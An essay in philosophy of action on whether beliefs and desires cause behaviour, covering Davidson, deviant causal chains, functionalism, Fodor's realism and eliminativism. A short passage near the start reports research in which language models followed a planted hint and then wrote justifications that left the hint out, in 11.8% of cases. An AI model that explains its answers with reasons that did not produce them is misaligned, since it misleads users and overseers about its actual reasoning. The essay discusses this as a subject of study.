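# Do stated goals and reasons cause what agents do? Realism and eliminativism about intentional explanation

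## What it means to explain an action by a reason

An intentional explanation accounts for behaviour by citing what someone believes, wants or intends. "Intentional" here means "about something", as a belief that it will rain is about the weather. People routinely explain each other's behaviour this way, and economists do the same when they trace a price swing to what traders expected. Philosophers disagree about what these explanations achieve. When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were sure that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson did most to overturn that consensus, and the causal view is now often treated as obvious. A minority of philosophers reject intentional explanation altogether because they think beliefs and desires do not exist. The dispute now extends to language models,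 which also produce text that offers reasons for their outputs.

Suppose Ana leaves a party at eleven. She is tired, and she also wants to avoid Ben, who has just come in. Either would make sense of her going home. When a friend asks about it the next day, Ana says she left because she was tired.

In the other case, a researcher gives a language model a multiple-choice question and a hint that the answer is B, such as a remark that a professor favours B. The model answers B. When the researcher asks why, the model writes a justification based on the subject matter and never mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, the models did not acknowledge the hint anywhere in their text.

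One natural test of whether a stated reason is the real one is whether it made the difference to what the agent did. By this test, Ana's tiredness was her real reason if she would have stayed had she felt fresh, and would have gone home even if Ben had never come. The model's justification is genuine if the considerations it lists led to B and would have done so without the hint. A researcher can check part of this by rerunning the question without the hint, but nobody can rerun Ana's evening. The test can mislead, however, when another reason would soon have led to the same action. Perhaps Ana was so tired that she would soon have gone home even without Ben, but she left when she did because she saw him.

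### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers arranged in layers of computation. Training adjusts these numbers so that the network predicts how a text continues. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. It uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

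Models produce two sorts of text that look like reasons. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and a self-explanation is an account of the answer that the model writes when asked for one. Because each new token depends on the text before it, a chain of thought can help cause the answer that follows. A self-explanation written after the answer, like Ana's remark to her friend, comes too late to cause what it explains and can at most accurately report the cause.

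### Beliefs, desires and folk psychology

Ana's belief that Ben is at the party and her desire not to meet him are propositional attitudes, which are mental states that have a proposition as their object. The proposition is the content of the attitude, and different attitudes can have the same content. For example, Ana may fear that Ben will speak to her while Ben hopes that he will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts propositional attitudes into belief-like and desire-like states by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it does not, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire. If Ana runs into Ben on the stairs, her desire is unsatisfied rather than false.

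People can have an attitude without thinking about it. Ana may have wanted to avoid Ben for months, even when she wasn't thinking about him, and that desire may influence what she does on a particular evening without her noticing. Her friends may recognise the desire before she does.

Tiredness is a bodily condition and has no proposition as its object. When Ana gives it as her reason, her listener fills in the attitudes that explain her action: she noticed that she was tired, she wanted to rest, and she thought that going home would let her. Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people in this way folk psychology. Its central generalisation is roughly that a person who wants something, and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, will tend to do it unless something interferes. A stronger desire can interfere, as when a thirsty man stays on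 the couch. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the best-known attack on folk psychology, even Paul Churchland grants that people use it to predict one another with remarkable success.

However, an observer could correctly predict that Ana will leave and still not know why she does. She wants to rest and she wants to avoid Ben, and the generalisation gives the same prediction when applied to either wish.

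Some philosophers extend the vocabulary of belief and desire to machines. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people will hardly understand AI systems without knowing their goals, which correspond to desires, and their models of the world, which correspond to beliefs. This is a claim about what understanding requires, and researchers have to find out whether a given language model has such states.

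### Reasons that justify, motivate or merely explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons by the questions they answer. A normative, or justifying, reason favours an action. A motivating reason is one for which the agent acted. An explanatory reason helps to account for the action, whether or not it favoured the action or motivated the agent. In the entry's example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a justifying reason, and it may be her motivating reason too. If she introduces the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the reduction in obesity still justifies the tax but is not her reason for introducing it.

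When an agent is mistaken, the reason that motivates them can differ from the reason that explains their action. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. As he sees it, her infidelity is his reason for killing her. Since she was faithful, the killing is explained instead by the fact that he believed she wasn't. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* adds that his jealousy also explains the murder, although he does not treat it as a point in favour of killing her.

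Ana's answer is ambiguous in the same way. "Because I was tired" might mean that she took her tiredness as a reason to go home, and went for that reason. It might also mean that tiredness had left her too impatient to face a conversation with Ben, and she went home to avoid one. In that case her answer is true but misleads her friend about her reason. The hint's effect can be ambiguous in a similar way. It might raise the probability of B because the network treats the professor's opinion as evidence, or it might raise it without being treated as evidence, much as tiredness can make someone impatient.

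Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a motivating reason is. Davidson identified it with a pair of mental states, roughly a desire and a belief. Most writers now hold that it is the consideration the agent had in mind, since Ana, on her way to the door, is thinking about Ben, not her own beliefs. The disagreement is partly verbal, and even if Ana's reason was that Ben had arrived, we can still ask whether her believing it caused her to leave.

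### Existence, causation and truthful report

Discussions of whether people "really" act for their reasons tend to conflate three questions: whether states such as beliefs and desires exist, whether, if so, they cause behaviour in virtue of their content, and whether a particular report of them is true.

Someone might deny that states such as desires exist. Suppose a complete science of Ana's brain described everything that happened between Ben's arrival and the door closing, and nothing in the description resembled a desire to avoid Ben. Ana would then have had no such desire that could cause her to leave, or that she could report or conceal.

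Suppose instead that Ana does have the desire. The fact that it is about Ben might still have no effect on what she does. Her legs moved because certain nerve cells fired, and those cells might have fired in exactly the same way whatever the desire was about. Epiphenomenalism about content is the view that mental states such as this desire are real, but what they are about makes no difference to behavior.

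Even if desires exist and cause actions by virtue of what they are about, Ana's report can still be false. She may have had both desires, but gone home only because of the one concerning Ben and not because she wished to rest. The Stanford entry on reasons gives the example of someone who has two reasons to hoover early in the morning, lack of time later and the chance to annoy a neighbour, but acts on only one. Davidson based his case for the causal view on that possibility. He also allowed that people can be wrong about their own reasons, in a passage quoted in Speaks's *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (2004). Ana may be lying out of tact, or she may be confabulating, which means sincerely giving a false account without realising she has made it up.

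Keeping the questions apart prevents some bad inferences. An experiment in which people misstate their reasons does not show that reasons are unreal. If anything, calling their reports mistaken assumes that reasons are real, since saying that Ana named the wrong desire implies that another one moved her. The existence of desires also does not guarantee that anyone describes theirs accurately. With the language model, researchers can determine whether the report is true without settling the other questions. If the considerations in the justification played no part in producing B, the justification is a false account of the answer, whether or not anything in the network counts as a belief.

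### Events as causes and the properties that matter

The phrase "in virtue of their content" relies on a distinction between an event that causes something and the property of that event that matters to the effect. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's standard example, a soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. Her words have a meaning, and her singing causes the glass to break, but it breaks because of the pitch and force of the sound. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* points out that the effect would have been the same if the sounds had meant nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives a similar example, in which a square paperweight dropped into soft clay leaves a dent. The dent's outline depends on the paperweight's shape and its depth on the paperweight's mass, while the paperweight's colour and price affect neither.

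Most philosophers of mind now take a mental event to be a physical event in the brain. On that assumption, we can accept that Ana's desire to avoid Ben caused her to leave, because the desire is an event in her brain and that event caused her to leave. It is less clear whether its being a desire about Ben matters to the effect, like the pitch of the note, or is irrelevant to it, like the meaning of the words. *Functional Explanations* (2014) objects that it is not enough for the cause to have a psychological description. If that description is irrelevant to why the behaviour occurred, it is hard to see how having that particular reason counts as causing the action.

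The soprano can run a test by singing the same note on a nonsense syllable. No test as clean exists for Ana, because nobody knows how to change what her desire is about while leaving the rest of her brain as it was. Language models raise the same issue, although researchers can alter their activations directly. Some pattern of activations caused the model to answer B, but the claim that it did so because it represented the professor's opinion is a further one.

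### Reduction and elimination

A physical explanation of Ana's behaviour does not by itself show that she had no desires. Physicists discovered that light is electromagnetic radiation, and corrected much of what people had thought about it, without concluding that there is no light. Doctors, by contrast, stopped believing in demons once they could explain bizarre behaviour by disorders of the brain, because nothing in those explanations resembled a malevolent spirit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* uses these two cases to distinguish reduction, which identifies a familiar kind of thing with something physical, from elimination, which concludes that the kind never existed. Saying that Ana's behaviour was only neurons firing, or that a language model's is only arithmetic, leaves open whether desires should be reduced or eliminated.

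In 1960, W. V. O. Quine doubted that there was much difference between rejecting mental states and explaining them as physical states. He asked whether a physicalist who redescribes anger as a bodily state has rejected anger or given a theory of it. A test drawn from the work of David Lewis helps distinguish the two. Everyday talk assigns each mental state a role, which consists of its causes and effects. If a physical state fills that role closely enough, the mental state exists and is that physical state. If nothing comes close, the mental state does not exist. The test does not settle how closely a physical state must fit the role.

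Some philosophers draw a milder conclusion than elimination. They hold that the states folk psychology describes exist, but that its categories are not useful to science. Weeds, for example, exist, but botany has no use for "weed" as a category because the word groups plants by what gardeners dislike. Paul Griffiths argues that "emotion" lumps together states that work by different mechanisms, and that scientific psychology should therefore drop the term. Someone who held this view of desires could agree that Ana wanted to avoid Ben and still expect a science of the mind to classify her state differently.

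### Four positions

Four positions dominate the debate.

| Position | Do beliefs and desires exist? | Do they cause behaviour in virtue of their content? | Can Ana's "because I was tired" give her true reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, as internal states | Yes | Yes, if her wish to rest caused her to leave |
| Interpretivism | Yes; to have them is to behave in a pattern best predicted by ascribing them | Not as separate inner parts; interpretivists differ on whether a pattern can be a cause | Yes, if it belongs to the best overall interpretation of what she does |
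| Non-causalism | Yes | Beside the point, since a reason explanation does not name a cause | Yes, if rest was what she was leaving for |
| Eliminativism | No | No, since there is nothing to do the causing | No, since the wish it implies does not exist |

Epiphenomenalism has no row of its own. A few psychologists, including Daniel Wegner, defend a version of it for conscious willing, but philosophers mostly raise it as an objection to realism. Critics argue that realists' account of how mind and brain are related leaves content with no causal role, and realists try to show that it does not.

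Realists, interpretivists and non-causalists all accept that Ana might be wrong about why she left, but they disagree about what would make her wrong. A realist would say that she has named a state that did not cause her to leave. An interpretivist would say that her answer fits badly with the rest of her conduct, such as leaving other parties soon after Ben arrived. A non-causalist would say that she has misdescribed what she was trying to achieve.

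## Realism: reasons are causes of action

Realists hold that beliefs and desires cause behaviour in virtue of their content. The modern defence of this view begins with Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that people's reasons cause what they do, but he said little about what kind of inner state a reason is. Philosophers who wanted a fuller realism, especially Jerry Fodor, had to work that out separately.

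### Davidson's argument

A reason explains an action only if it shows what appealed to the agent about acting that way. Davidson therefore held that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and believes that the action is of that kind. He called this attitude a "pro attitude", a term that covers desires, moral principles, lifelong tastes and passing fancies. The agent need not approve of the action. A man might have an urge all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

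Davidson called the attitude and the belief together the primary reason for the action. Speakers usually mention only one of the two, or neither, because their listeners can supply the rest. Ana, for example, mentions neither when she says she was tired.

A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Suppose that Ana shuts the front door behind her and wakes the hosts' baby. On Davidson's view, leaving the party and waking the baby are a single action with two descriptions. Her wish to rest explains why she left the party. It doesn't explain why she woke the baby, since she never thought that waking a baby would help her rest. In a slightly simplified form, his condition is:

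> R is an agent's primary reason for doing A, under the description d, only if R consists of the agent's favourable attitude towards actions with some property F and the agent's belief that A, under the description d, has F.

Ana has two pairs that meet this condition. She wants to rest and believes that she can rest at home, and she wants to avoid Ben and believes that he won't follow her there. Suppose she left only because of Ben. Both pairs made leaving reasonable from her point of view, and she had both when she left, so something else must distinguish the pair she acted on. We express the difference by saying that she left *because* she wanted to avoid Ben, and Davidson concluded that this "because" is causal. Her wish to avoid Ben, together with the matching belief, caused her to leave, and her wish to rest did not.

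Some of Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, without any appeal to causes. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm before a turn. We understand the movement once we see it as signalling. Davidson replied that the driver might know he ought to signal, yet raise his arm for a different reason. He might be waving to a friend. Calling the movement a signal explains it only if he raised his arm because he wanted to signal, and the philosophers were trying to understand what that "because" means.

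Davidson acknowledged that the argument depends on there being no better account of "because", and he recommended the causal view "failing a satisfactory alternative". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, philosophers now call the demand that non-causalists find another way to distinguish the reason an agent acted on from a reason she merely had "Davidson's Challenge".

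Davidson argued that a desire can cause an action even if the agent has had it for a long time. We say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, though the defect may have been there for years and some event must also have set off the collapse. Similarly, Ana may have wanted to avoid Ben for months, and seeing him come in triggered what she did at eleven o'clock.

Davidson also argued that we can know a cause without knowing a law. Someone who sees a rock hit a window and break it knows what broke the window, even if nobody can say in general which blows will break which windows. He thought that every case of cause and effect must fall under some law, but that the law behind an action need not mention beliefs or desires. It might belong to neurology, chemistry or physics.

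This makes it easier to accept that reasons are causes, but it doesn't show that their content matters. Ana's desire, like the soprano's song, might have had the same effect whatever it was about.

The argument also doesn't show that a separate inner state caused the action. *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013) distinguishes the claim that reason explanations are causal from the claim that reasons are mental states that cause actions. Some philosophers accept only the first claim. They might say, for example, that Ana would have stayed if Ben hadn't come, and that general facts about how people behave support this. They can say so without identifying anything inside her as the cause.

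Many later causalists have added intentions to the account. Michael Bratman argued that desires alone don't settle what a person will do. Someone may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, and still not go until they intend to. In what philosophers now call the standard story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes the movement. Ana might have had both wishes all evening before she formed the intention to leave.

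### Deviant causal chains

Speaks points out that the 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions for acting for a reason. In a later essay, Davidson showed why they are not sufficient, using the example of a mountaineer who is holding another man on a rope. The mountaineer wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief favour letting go, and they cause his hand to open, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Something similar could happen to Ana if her wish to get away from Ben flustered her so badly that she tripped and fell out the open door.

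Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong before he has done anything. In other cases it goes wrong after the agent acts, as in an example Davidson borrowed from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally and wanted his victim dead, but he did not kill him intentionally.

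Davidson answered that the desire and belief must cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of saying what that way was. Adding another mental state to the chain doesn't help. As Keil argues in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, could form an intention to let go, and that intention could make him lose control of his hands.

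One proposal is that an action is intentional only if events follow the agent's plan. On this view, the gunman did not kill intentionally, because he planned to kill with a bullet and the pigs were no part of his plan. Keil objects that hardly anything happens exactly as planned. Plans leave out most of the detail of what will happen, so we cannot use them to determine which departures matter. The proposal also helps little with the climber's case, because his hand opens before he has started to carry out a plan.

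Myles Brand and Alfred Mele require the mental state to be the immediate cause of the movement, which rules out cases where an attack of nerves comes between them. Keil replies that there is normally some gap between an intention and a movement, even in plainly intentional actions. John Bishop doubts that the idea of an immediate cause makes sense, since between any two points on a line there is always another.

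Bishop and Christopher Peacocke look instead at how the movement would have varied with the circumstances. A climber who lets go on purpose will open his fingers wider if the rope is sticky, and will undo a safety latch if he notices one holding the rope. The unnerved climber's hand makes no such adjustments. This explains much of what is wrong in his case, but Peacocke saw that a movement can vary with an intention and still not be the agent's own. He imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions from his brain and chooses to produce the matching movements. He therefore excluded causal chains that pass through another person's intentions, which seems to exclude too much. If an assistant merely relayed signals that the patient's damaged nerves couldn't carry, most of us would still say that the patient had moved his own arm.

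Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is going on, and that causalists were wrong to concentrate on what happens beforehand. The climber doesn't guide his hand. Causalists can accept this, but they have to explain guidance without assuming that the agent is in control, because control is part of what they set out to explain. Several have offered such accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue the causal theory and start from control.

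Alvin Goldman thought it unfair to expect a philosopher to describe the normal route from desire to movement, and suggested leaving that to neurophysiology. Keil answers that there is no natural difference between normal and deviant routes, just as there is no chemical difference between a medicine's effects and its side effects, which are simply the effects nobody wanted. Neurophysiologists could look for what the deviant cases have in common only after someone had told them which cases were deviant. Mele replies that, at least in cases like the climber's, nervousness may interrupt the system that controls movement, and physiologists could detect that.

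The proposals that fit best with realism appeal to content. Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, defends a solution that assumes mental states have their effects in virtue of their contents. On this view, the climber's case is deviant because the contents of his desire and belief do not explain why his hand opened. Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, thinks that Davidson created the problem by treating whether a reason justifies an action separately from whether it causes the action. Moya compares acting for a reason to drawing a conclusion. People who reason properly accept a conclusion because they see that the premises support it, and people who act for a reason act because they see how the action serves their ends. But the same problem can arise one step later, because the climber might see that letting go would serve his ends and be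 so unnerved by seeing this that his hand opens.

None of these solutions has won general agreement. This counts against Davidson's account as a definition of intentional action, but much less against the claim that reasons are causes. In the climber's case, everyone agrees that the desire had an effect, and the dispute is over what else was needed for an intentional action. Keil defends Davidson's pessimism, arguing that a complete statement of the conditions would amount to a strict law linking beliefs and desires to actions, and Davidson believed that there are no such laws. Some philosophers also argue that rival theories of action have their own versions of the problem.

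### Functionalism and multiple realization

The claim that desires cause actions leaves open what makes an inner state a desire. Functionalists hold that a state is a desire or a belief because of its causes and effects. A lock is anything that keeps a door shut until someone uses the right key or code, whether it works by metal pins or an electronic circuit. Likewise, a state is Ana's belief that Ben is at the party if it has the right causes, such as seeing him or hearing his voice, and the right effects.

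The effects depend on Ana's other attitudes. If she wants to avoid Ben, the belief will tend to make her leave. If she wants to borrow his car, it will tend to send her across the room towards him. We can't say what the belief does without mentioning desires, and we can't say what a desire does without mentioning beliefs. This looks circular, but David Lewis showed how to define all the states together. We write down what folk psychology says about them and replace each mental term with a variable. A toy version with only two states might read:

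> There are states x and y such that Ben's walking into view causes x, Ben's past rudeness causes y, and x and y together cause Ana to leave.

The sentence contains no words for beliefs or desires. If two states inside Ana fit it, the one in the place of x is her belief and the one in the place of y is her desire. A full version would cover every kind of attitude and all the ways they interact.

On Davidson's view, citing a desire can explain an action even if a desire is by definition something that causes certain actions. He compared this with saying that sugar dissolves in water because it is soluble. He accepted that the explanation of the sugar is fairly trivial, since dissolving in water is the only test of being soluble. But a desire shows itself in many ways, so citing one tells us more. Ana's wish to avoid Ben explains why she left, and it also shows in her relief when he cancels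 a dinner and in the route she takes to work.

Functionalism implies that physically different things can be in the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realization. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, though their brains are so different that they probably share no physical state that could be hunger. The physical state that plays a mental state's role on a given occasion is called its realizer. Ana's belief that Ben is at the party may have a different realizer from her friend's, and her own may have a different one next year. So if neuroscientists found no pattern of brain activity common to everyone who believes that it is raining, that would not show that nobody believes it. But multiple realization invites the objection that the realizer causes everything attributed to the mental state, which itself causes nothing.

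Functionalism also doesn't explain what it is about a brain that gives beliefs the roles functionalists say they have. A person can have any of an enormous number of beliefs, and each has effects that suit its content. For example, the belief that Ben is at the party makes Ana expect to hear his voice, and the belief that the bus is late makes her expect a wait.

### Fodor's representational realism

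Fodor defended realism about attitudes such as belief and desire in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). He counted someone as a realist only if they accepted that there are mental states that meet three conditions. The states have content, so they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They have causes and effects. And common-sense generalizations about beliefs and desires are largely true of them.

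He then proposed that such states are relations to representations in the head. To believe that Ben is at the party is to have an inner symbol that means "Ben is at the party" and to use it as the brain uses beliefs, for instance in drawing conclusions and choosing means to a goal. Hoping that he is there involves a symbol with the same meaning but a different functional role, which is to say that the brain uses it differently. Philosophers often describe this with the metaphor of a "belief box" and a "hope box" that can hold the same sentence.

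Fodor's main argument for realism was that folk psychology works. In his example, a stranger phones him in New York and invites him to lecture in Arizona the following Tuesday. When Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight, the stranger can predict where he will be several days later and thousands of miles away. The prediction relies on assumptions about what Fodor believes, wants and intends. If he isn't there, a problem with the airline is a more likely explanation than a mistake in those assumptions. No physicist or neuroscientist could make the same prediction from the movements of Fodor's body during the call. Fodor argued that the best explanation of this success is that folk psychology is roughly true, and therefore that people have the states it describes.

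The argument is good evidence that something in Fodor's head keeps track of the arrangement from the call until the flight, but weaker evidence about what that something is like. Churchland accepts that the predictions succeed but denies that this shows the theory to be true, and an interpretivist can say that they succeed because people's behaviour is orderly, whatever produces it.

Fodor supported the claim that thoughts are made of symbols by observing that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that Ana is avoiding Ben, for example, can also think that Ben is avoiding Ana. We should expect this if the two thoughts are built from the same parts in a different order, as the two sentences are, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a separate, unstructured state. Critics reply that systems without sentence-like symbols might show the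 same pattern, and that people's thinking may be less systematic than Fodor assumed.

### How a process can respect meaning by working on form

If the brain is a physical system, it isn't obvious how it could move from one thought to another in a way that makes sense, because a symbol's meaning doesn't exert physical force. Fodor's answer came from the theory of computation that Alan Turing developed in the 1930s. A machine that responds only to the shapes of its symbols can still process them in ways that fit their meanings.

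Suppose that a machine stores these two sentences:

> IF BEN IS HERE THEN CARLA IS HERE

> BEN IS HERE

The machine follows a rule. Whenever it finds a sentence that begins with IF, it checks whether the words between IF and THEN match another stored sentence. If they do, it stores the words after THEN as a new sentence. Here it stores CARLA IS HERE. The machine only compares shapes, so it would do the same with nonsense words. But the rule never leads from true sentences to a false one, so a machine that follows it reasons correctly. In a real computer the shapes are patterns of voltage, and in a brain they would be patterns of activity in nerve cells.

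A rule for action can work the same way. One symbol represents a goal, another represents a way of reaching it, and a mechanism that responds to their shapes starts the movement. If Ana's goal had been to avoid Carla instead of Ben, the symbol would have had a different shape and led to different behaviour. On this account, content makes a difference to what people do because symbols with different contents have different shapes. Philosophers dispute whether that is enough for behaviour to happen *in virtue of* content, since the shapes alone seem to cause the behaviour.

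The account also needs to explain why a symbol means what it does. If a symbol simply meant whatever causes it to appear, Ana could never mistake Ben's brother for Ben. When the brother triggered her symbol for Ben, the symbol would mean "Ben or his brother", and she would be right. Fodor replied that the symbol still means Ben, since the brother triggers it only because Ben does, whereas Ben would still trigger it if Ana learned to tell them apart. Many philosophers have offered counterexamples, and there is no agreed theory of how inner symbols get their content.

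Fodor himself doubted that computation of this kind could explain all thinking. The machine's rule applies only to the sentences it is given, but almost anything Ana knows might matter when she decides whether to leave. She might remember that Ben is moving abroad tomorrow, or that her coat is in the room where he is standing. People usually notice what is relevant without going through everything they believe. Fodor thought nobody knew how a process that responds only to the shapes of particular symbols could do this.

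### What realism predicts

If Ana learned that the man at the door was Ben's brother, she might decide to stay. That would suggest that Ben was the reason she was leaving, but it would not favour realism, because people who hold the other views would expect the same behaviour. Realists and their opponents disagree about what would happen if someone could intervene in Ana's brain and change the belief directly.

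A realist like Fodor expects to find a state that realizes Ana's belief that Ben is at the party and that can, in principle, change without her other attitudes changing. If a scientist switched it off, Ana would no longer have Ben as a reason to leave, would answer "no" if asked whether he was there, and would stop expecting to hear his voice in the next room. She would still be tired and would still dislike him. The changes have to make sense for someone who has lost that particular belief. Keeping her at the party is not enough, since a blow to the head would do that too. The state may share nerve cells with many others, so long as some intervention can separate its effects from theirs.

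Eliminativists expect the search to fail because they think no inner state plays the role of a belief. Interpretivists don't need it to succeed, because they think Ana can have the belief whether or not a separate state corresponds to it. Non-causalists would say the experiment shows how her body works but doesn't settle what her purpose was in leaving.

The same kind of intervention could help answer Davidson's question about the two reasons. If a scientist removed Ana's desire to avoid Ben without changing her wish to rest, and she then stayed at the party, that would be strong evidence that avoiding Ben had been her reason for leaving. If she still left, the result would be harder to interpret, because her wish to rest might have caused her to leave only once the other desire was gone.

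## Eliminativism: there are no beliefs and desires to do the causing

Eliminativists, who deny that beliefs and desires exist, agree that something in Ana's brain moved her legs when she left the party. They think this cause is no more like a desire than a brain disorder is like a demon. Churchland gave the standard argument in 1981. Stephen Stich and William Ramsey later gave other arguments, which depend on how the mind stores and uses information.

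### Churchland's argument

Churchland thought that common sense supplies a theory of what happens inside people, and that neuroscientists will replace the theory instead of finding its states in the brain. Chemists did the same with phlogiston, a substance that people once thought burning things gave off. In outline, he argued:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and it posits beliefs and desires to explain behaviour.
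2. It leaves most of what the mind does unexplained.
3. It has hardly improved in 2,500 years.
4. Its categories do not fit with those of neuroscience and the other natural sciences.
5. When a better theory replaces one with this record, and contains nothing like its posits, we should conclude that the posits never existed.
6. So beliefs and desires probably do not exist.

He thought folk psychology was "quite probably" false, but he claimed only to have shown that people should take its elimination seriously.

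### Whether folk psychology is a theory

Churchland's main evidence that folk psychology is a theory is the form of its generalisations. Physicists state laws that relate numbers. A body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f/m*, whatever the numbers are. Folk psychology relates propositions in the same way:

> If x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, x believes that q.

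Here p and q can be any propositions. He also thought that this explains how we know that other people have minds. Ana's friend cannot observe her beliefs, but the hypothesis that she has them explains her actions better than rival hypotheses do. If that is our reason for accepting the hypothesis, a better rival could give us a reason to drop it.

Some philosophers deny that people use a theory at all. Bogdan (2015) describes folk psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, with no commitment to any particular design of the mind. Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman argue that we predict people by simulation. To work out what Ana will do, her friend imagines being tired and seeing Ben come in, and notices what he would decide. He relies on his own ability to make decisions, so he needs no laws about how people decide. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in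 *What is folk psychology?*, add that "folk psychology" is ambiguous. It can mean what people say about minds or whatever information in their brains lets them predict each other, and these might differ.

Eliminativists can do without the claim about theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminative materialism points out that they need only say that our concept of belief sets requirements that nothing in the world comes close to meeting. Cherubs don't appear in any scientific theory, but that is no reason to think they might exist. The reply succeeds, but eliminativists must then establish what our concept of belief requires, and philosophers disagree about that at least as much as they do about theories.

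### Unexplained phenomena and slow progress

Churchland listed phenomena that folk psychology fails to explain, including sleep, mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, how people catch a ball on the run, and how they see depth when the image on each retina is flat. He thought learning was the worst case. On the common-sense view, learning is acquiring beliefs, but infants and animals learn without language, and handling propositions is itself a skill people have to learn.

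Terence Horgan and James Woodward reply that a theory can leave much unexplained without being false. A good account of why people act might not explain sleep, just as a good account of the tides does not explain earthquakes. Churchland partly agreed, writing that the failures show folk psychology to be only superficial, not yet false. Memory is a harder case than sleep for defenders of folk psychology, because they use memory to explain action. They may say that Ana left early because she remembered how Ben had behaved last time, but they cannot explain how she retrieved that memory from everything else she knows.

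The charge of stagnation has two parts. People once explained the wind, the moon and the sea by their moods, but have since given up such explanations for almost everything except humans and other animals. Churchland also thought that we explain even humans hardly any better than Sophocles did. Defenders answer that folk psychology has inspired productive research in scientific psychology. A theory might also stay the same because it was right to begin with. Churchland replied that folk psychology is plainly imperfect and so had room to improve. The charge therefore depends on the list of failures and adds little evidence of its own.

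Eliminativists also argue from the failure of other folk theories. Common-sense views about motion, living things and disease turned out to be badly wrong, and the mind is a harder subject than any of those. But people test their views about each other every day, when they predict what others will do in order to meet or avoid them, and they had no such check on their views about disease. Fodor and others went further and took the success of these predictions as evidence that beliefs exist.

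### Neuroscience and the alchemist's defence

Paul Churchland thought folk psychology's greatest weakness was its poor fit with other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience support one another and together explain more and more of what people do, but none of them uses the concept of belief. Patricia Churchland added that it is hard to see what in the firing of nerve cells could correspond to the sentence-like structure of beliefs.

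Functionalists reply that if beliefs are multiply realizable, we should not expect neuroscience to have terms for them. Zenon Pylyshyn compared looking for beliefs in the wiring of the brain to looking for a program's symbols in the circuits of a computer.

Churchland replied that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way. Some alchemists explained the properties of materials by four spirits, including "mercury", which was supposed to make metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemists found no spirits, an alchemist might have said that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state. Anything is in that state if it reflects light, melts when heated and combines with other things in the right ways, whatever it is made of. Chemistry would then describe only the physical states that play these roles, and alchemy would survive. The same argument could protect phlogiston.

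The example shows that redefining a theory's posits as roles is not enough to save it, but it leaves open whether anything plays the role of a belief. Churchland accepted that the correct account of the mind might be functional, but he claimed that its states would be as unlike beliefs as the chemical elements are unlike the four spirits. That is a prediction about a theory nobody has yet produced. He sketched one in which brain states correspond to solids in a space of four or five dimensions, and the sentences a person would agree to are thin projections of those solids. By his own account, the sketch lacked any real substance. Eliminativists do not yet have a better explanation of why Ana went home, as chemists had a better explanation of burning when they gave up the phlogiston theory.

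### Stich's case for form without content

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich argued that if thinking is computation, psychologists can explain behaviour without mentioning what people's inner symbols are about. If brains work like the machine that stored CARLA IS HERE, Stich argued, psychologists need only the shapes of the symbols and the causal relations between them.

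He also thought content was a poor basis for classifying mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reasons were that descriptions by content are vague, overlook differences that affect behaviour, and break down for young children and people with mental illness. Suppose Ana's grandfather, who has dementia, still says "Ben is a lawyer" but can no longer say what lawyers do. There may be no good answer to whether he believes that Ben is a lawyer, but a psychologist could still describe exactly what he will say and which conclusions he will draw.

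Even if Stich's 1983 argument was right, beliefs might exist, as he noted. They could be like weeds, which are real although botanists don't need the category. Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objects on similar grounds to calling Griffiths, Edouard Machery and Valerie Hardcastle eliminativists. Stich's argument is a greater threat to the claim that beliefs cause behaviour in virtue of their content. If he was right, Ana has a state that made her leave, but a scientific explanation of her leaving would not mention that the state is about Ben.

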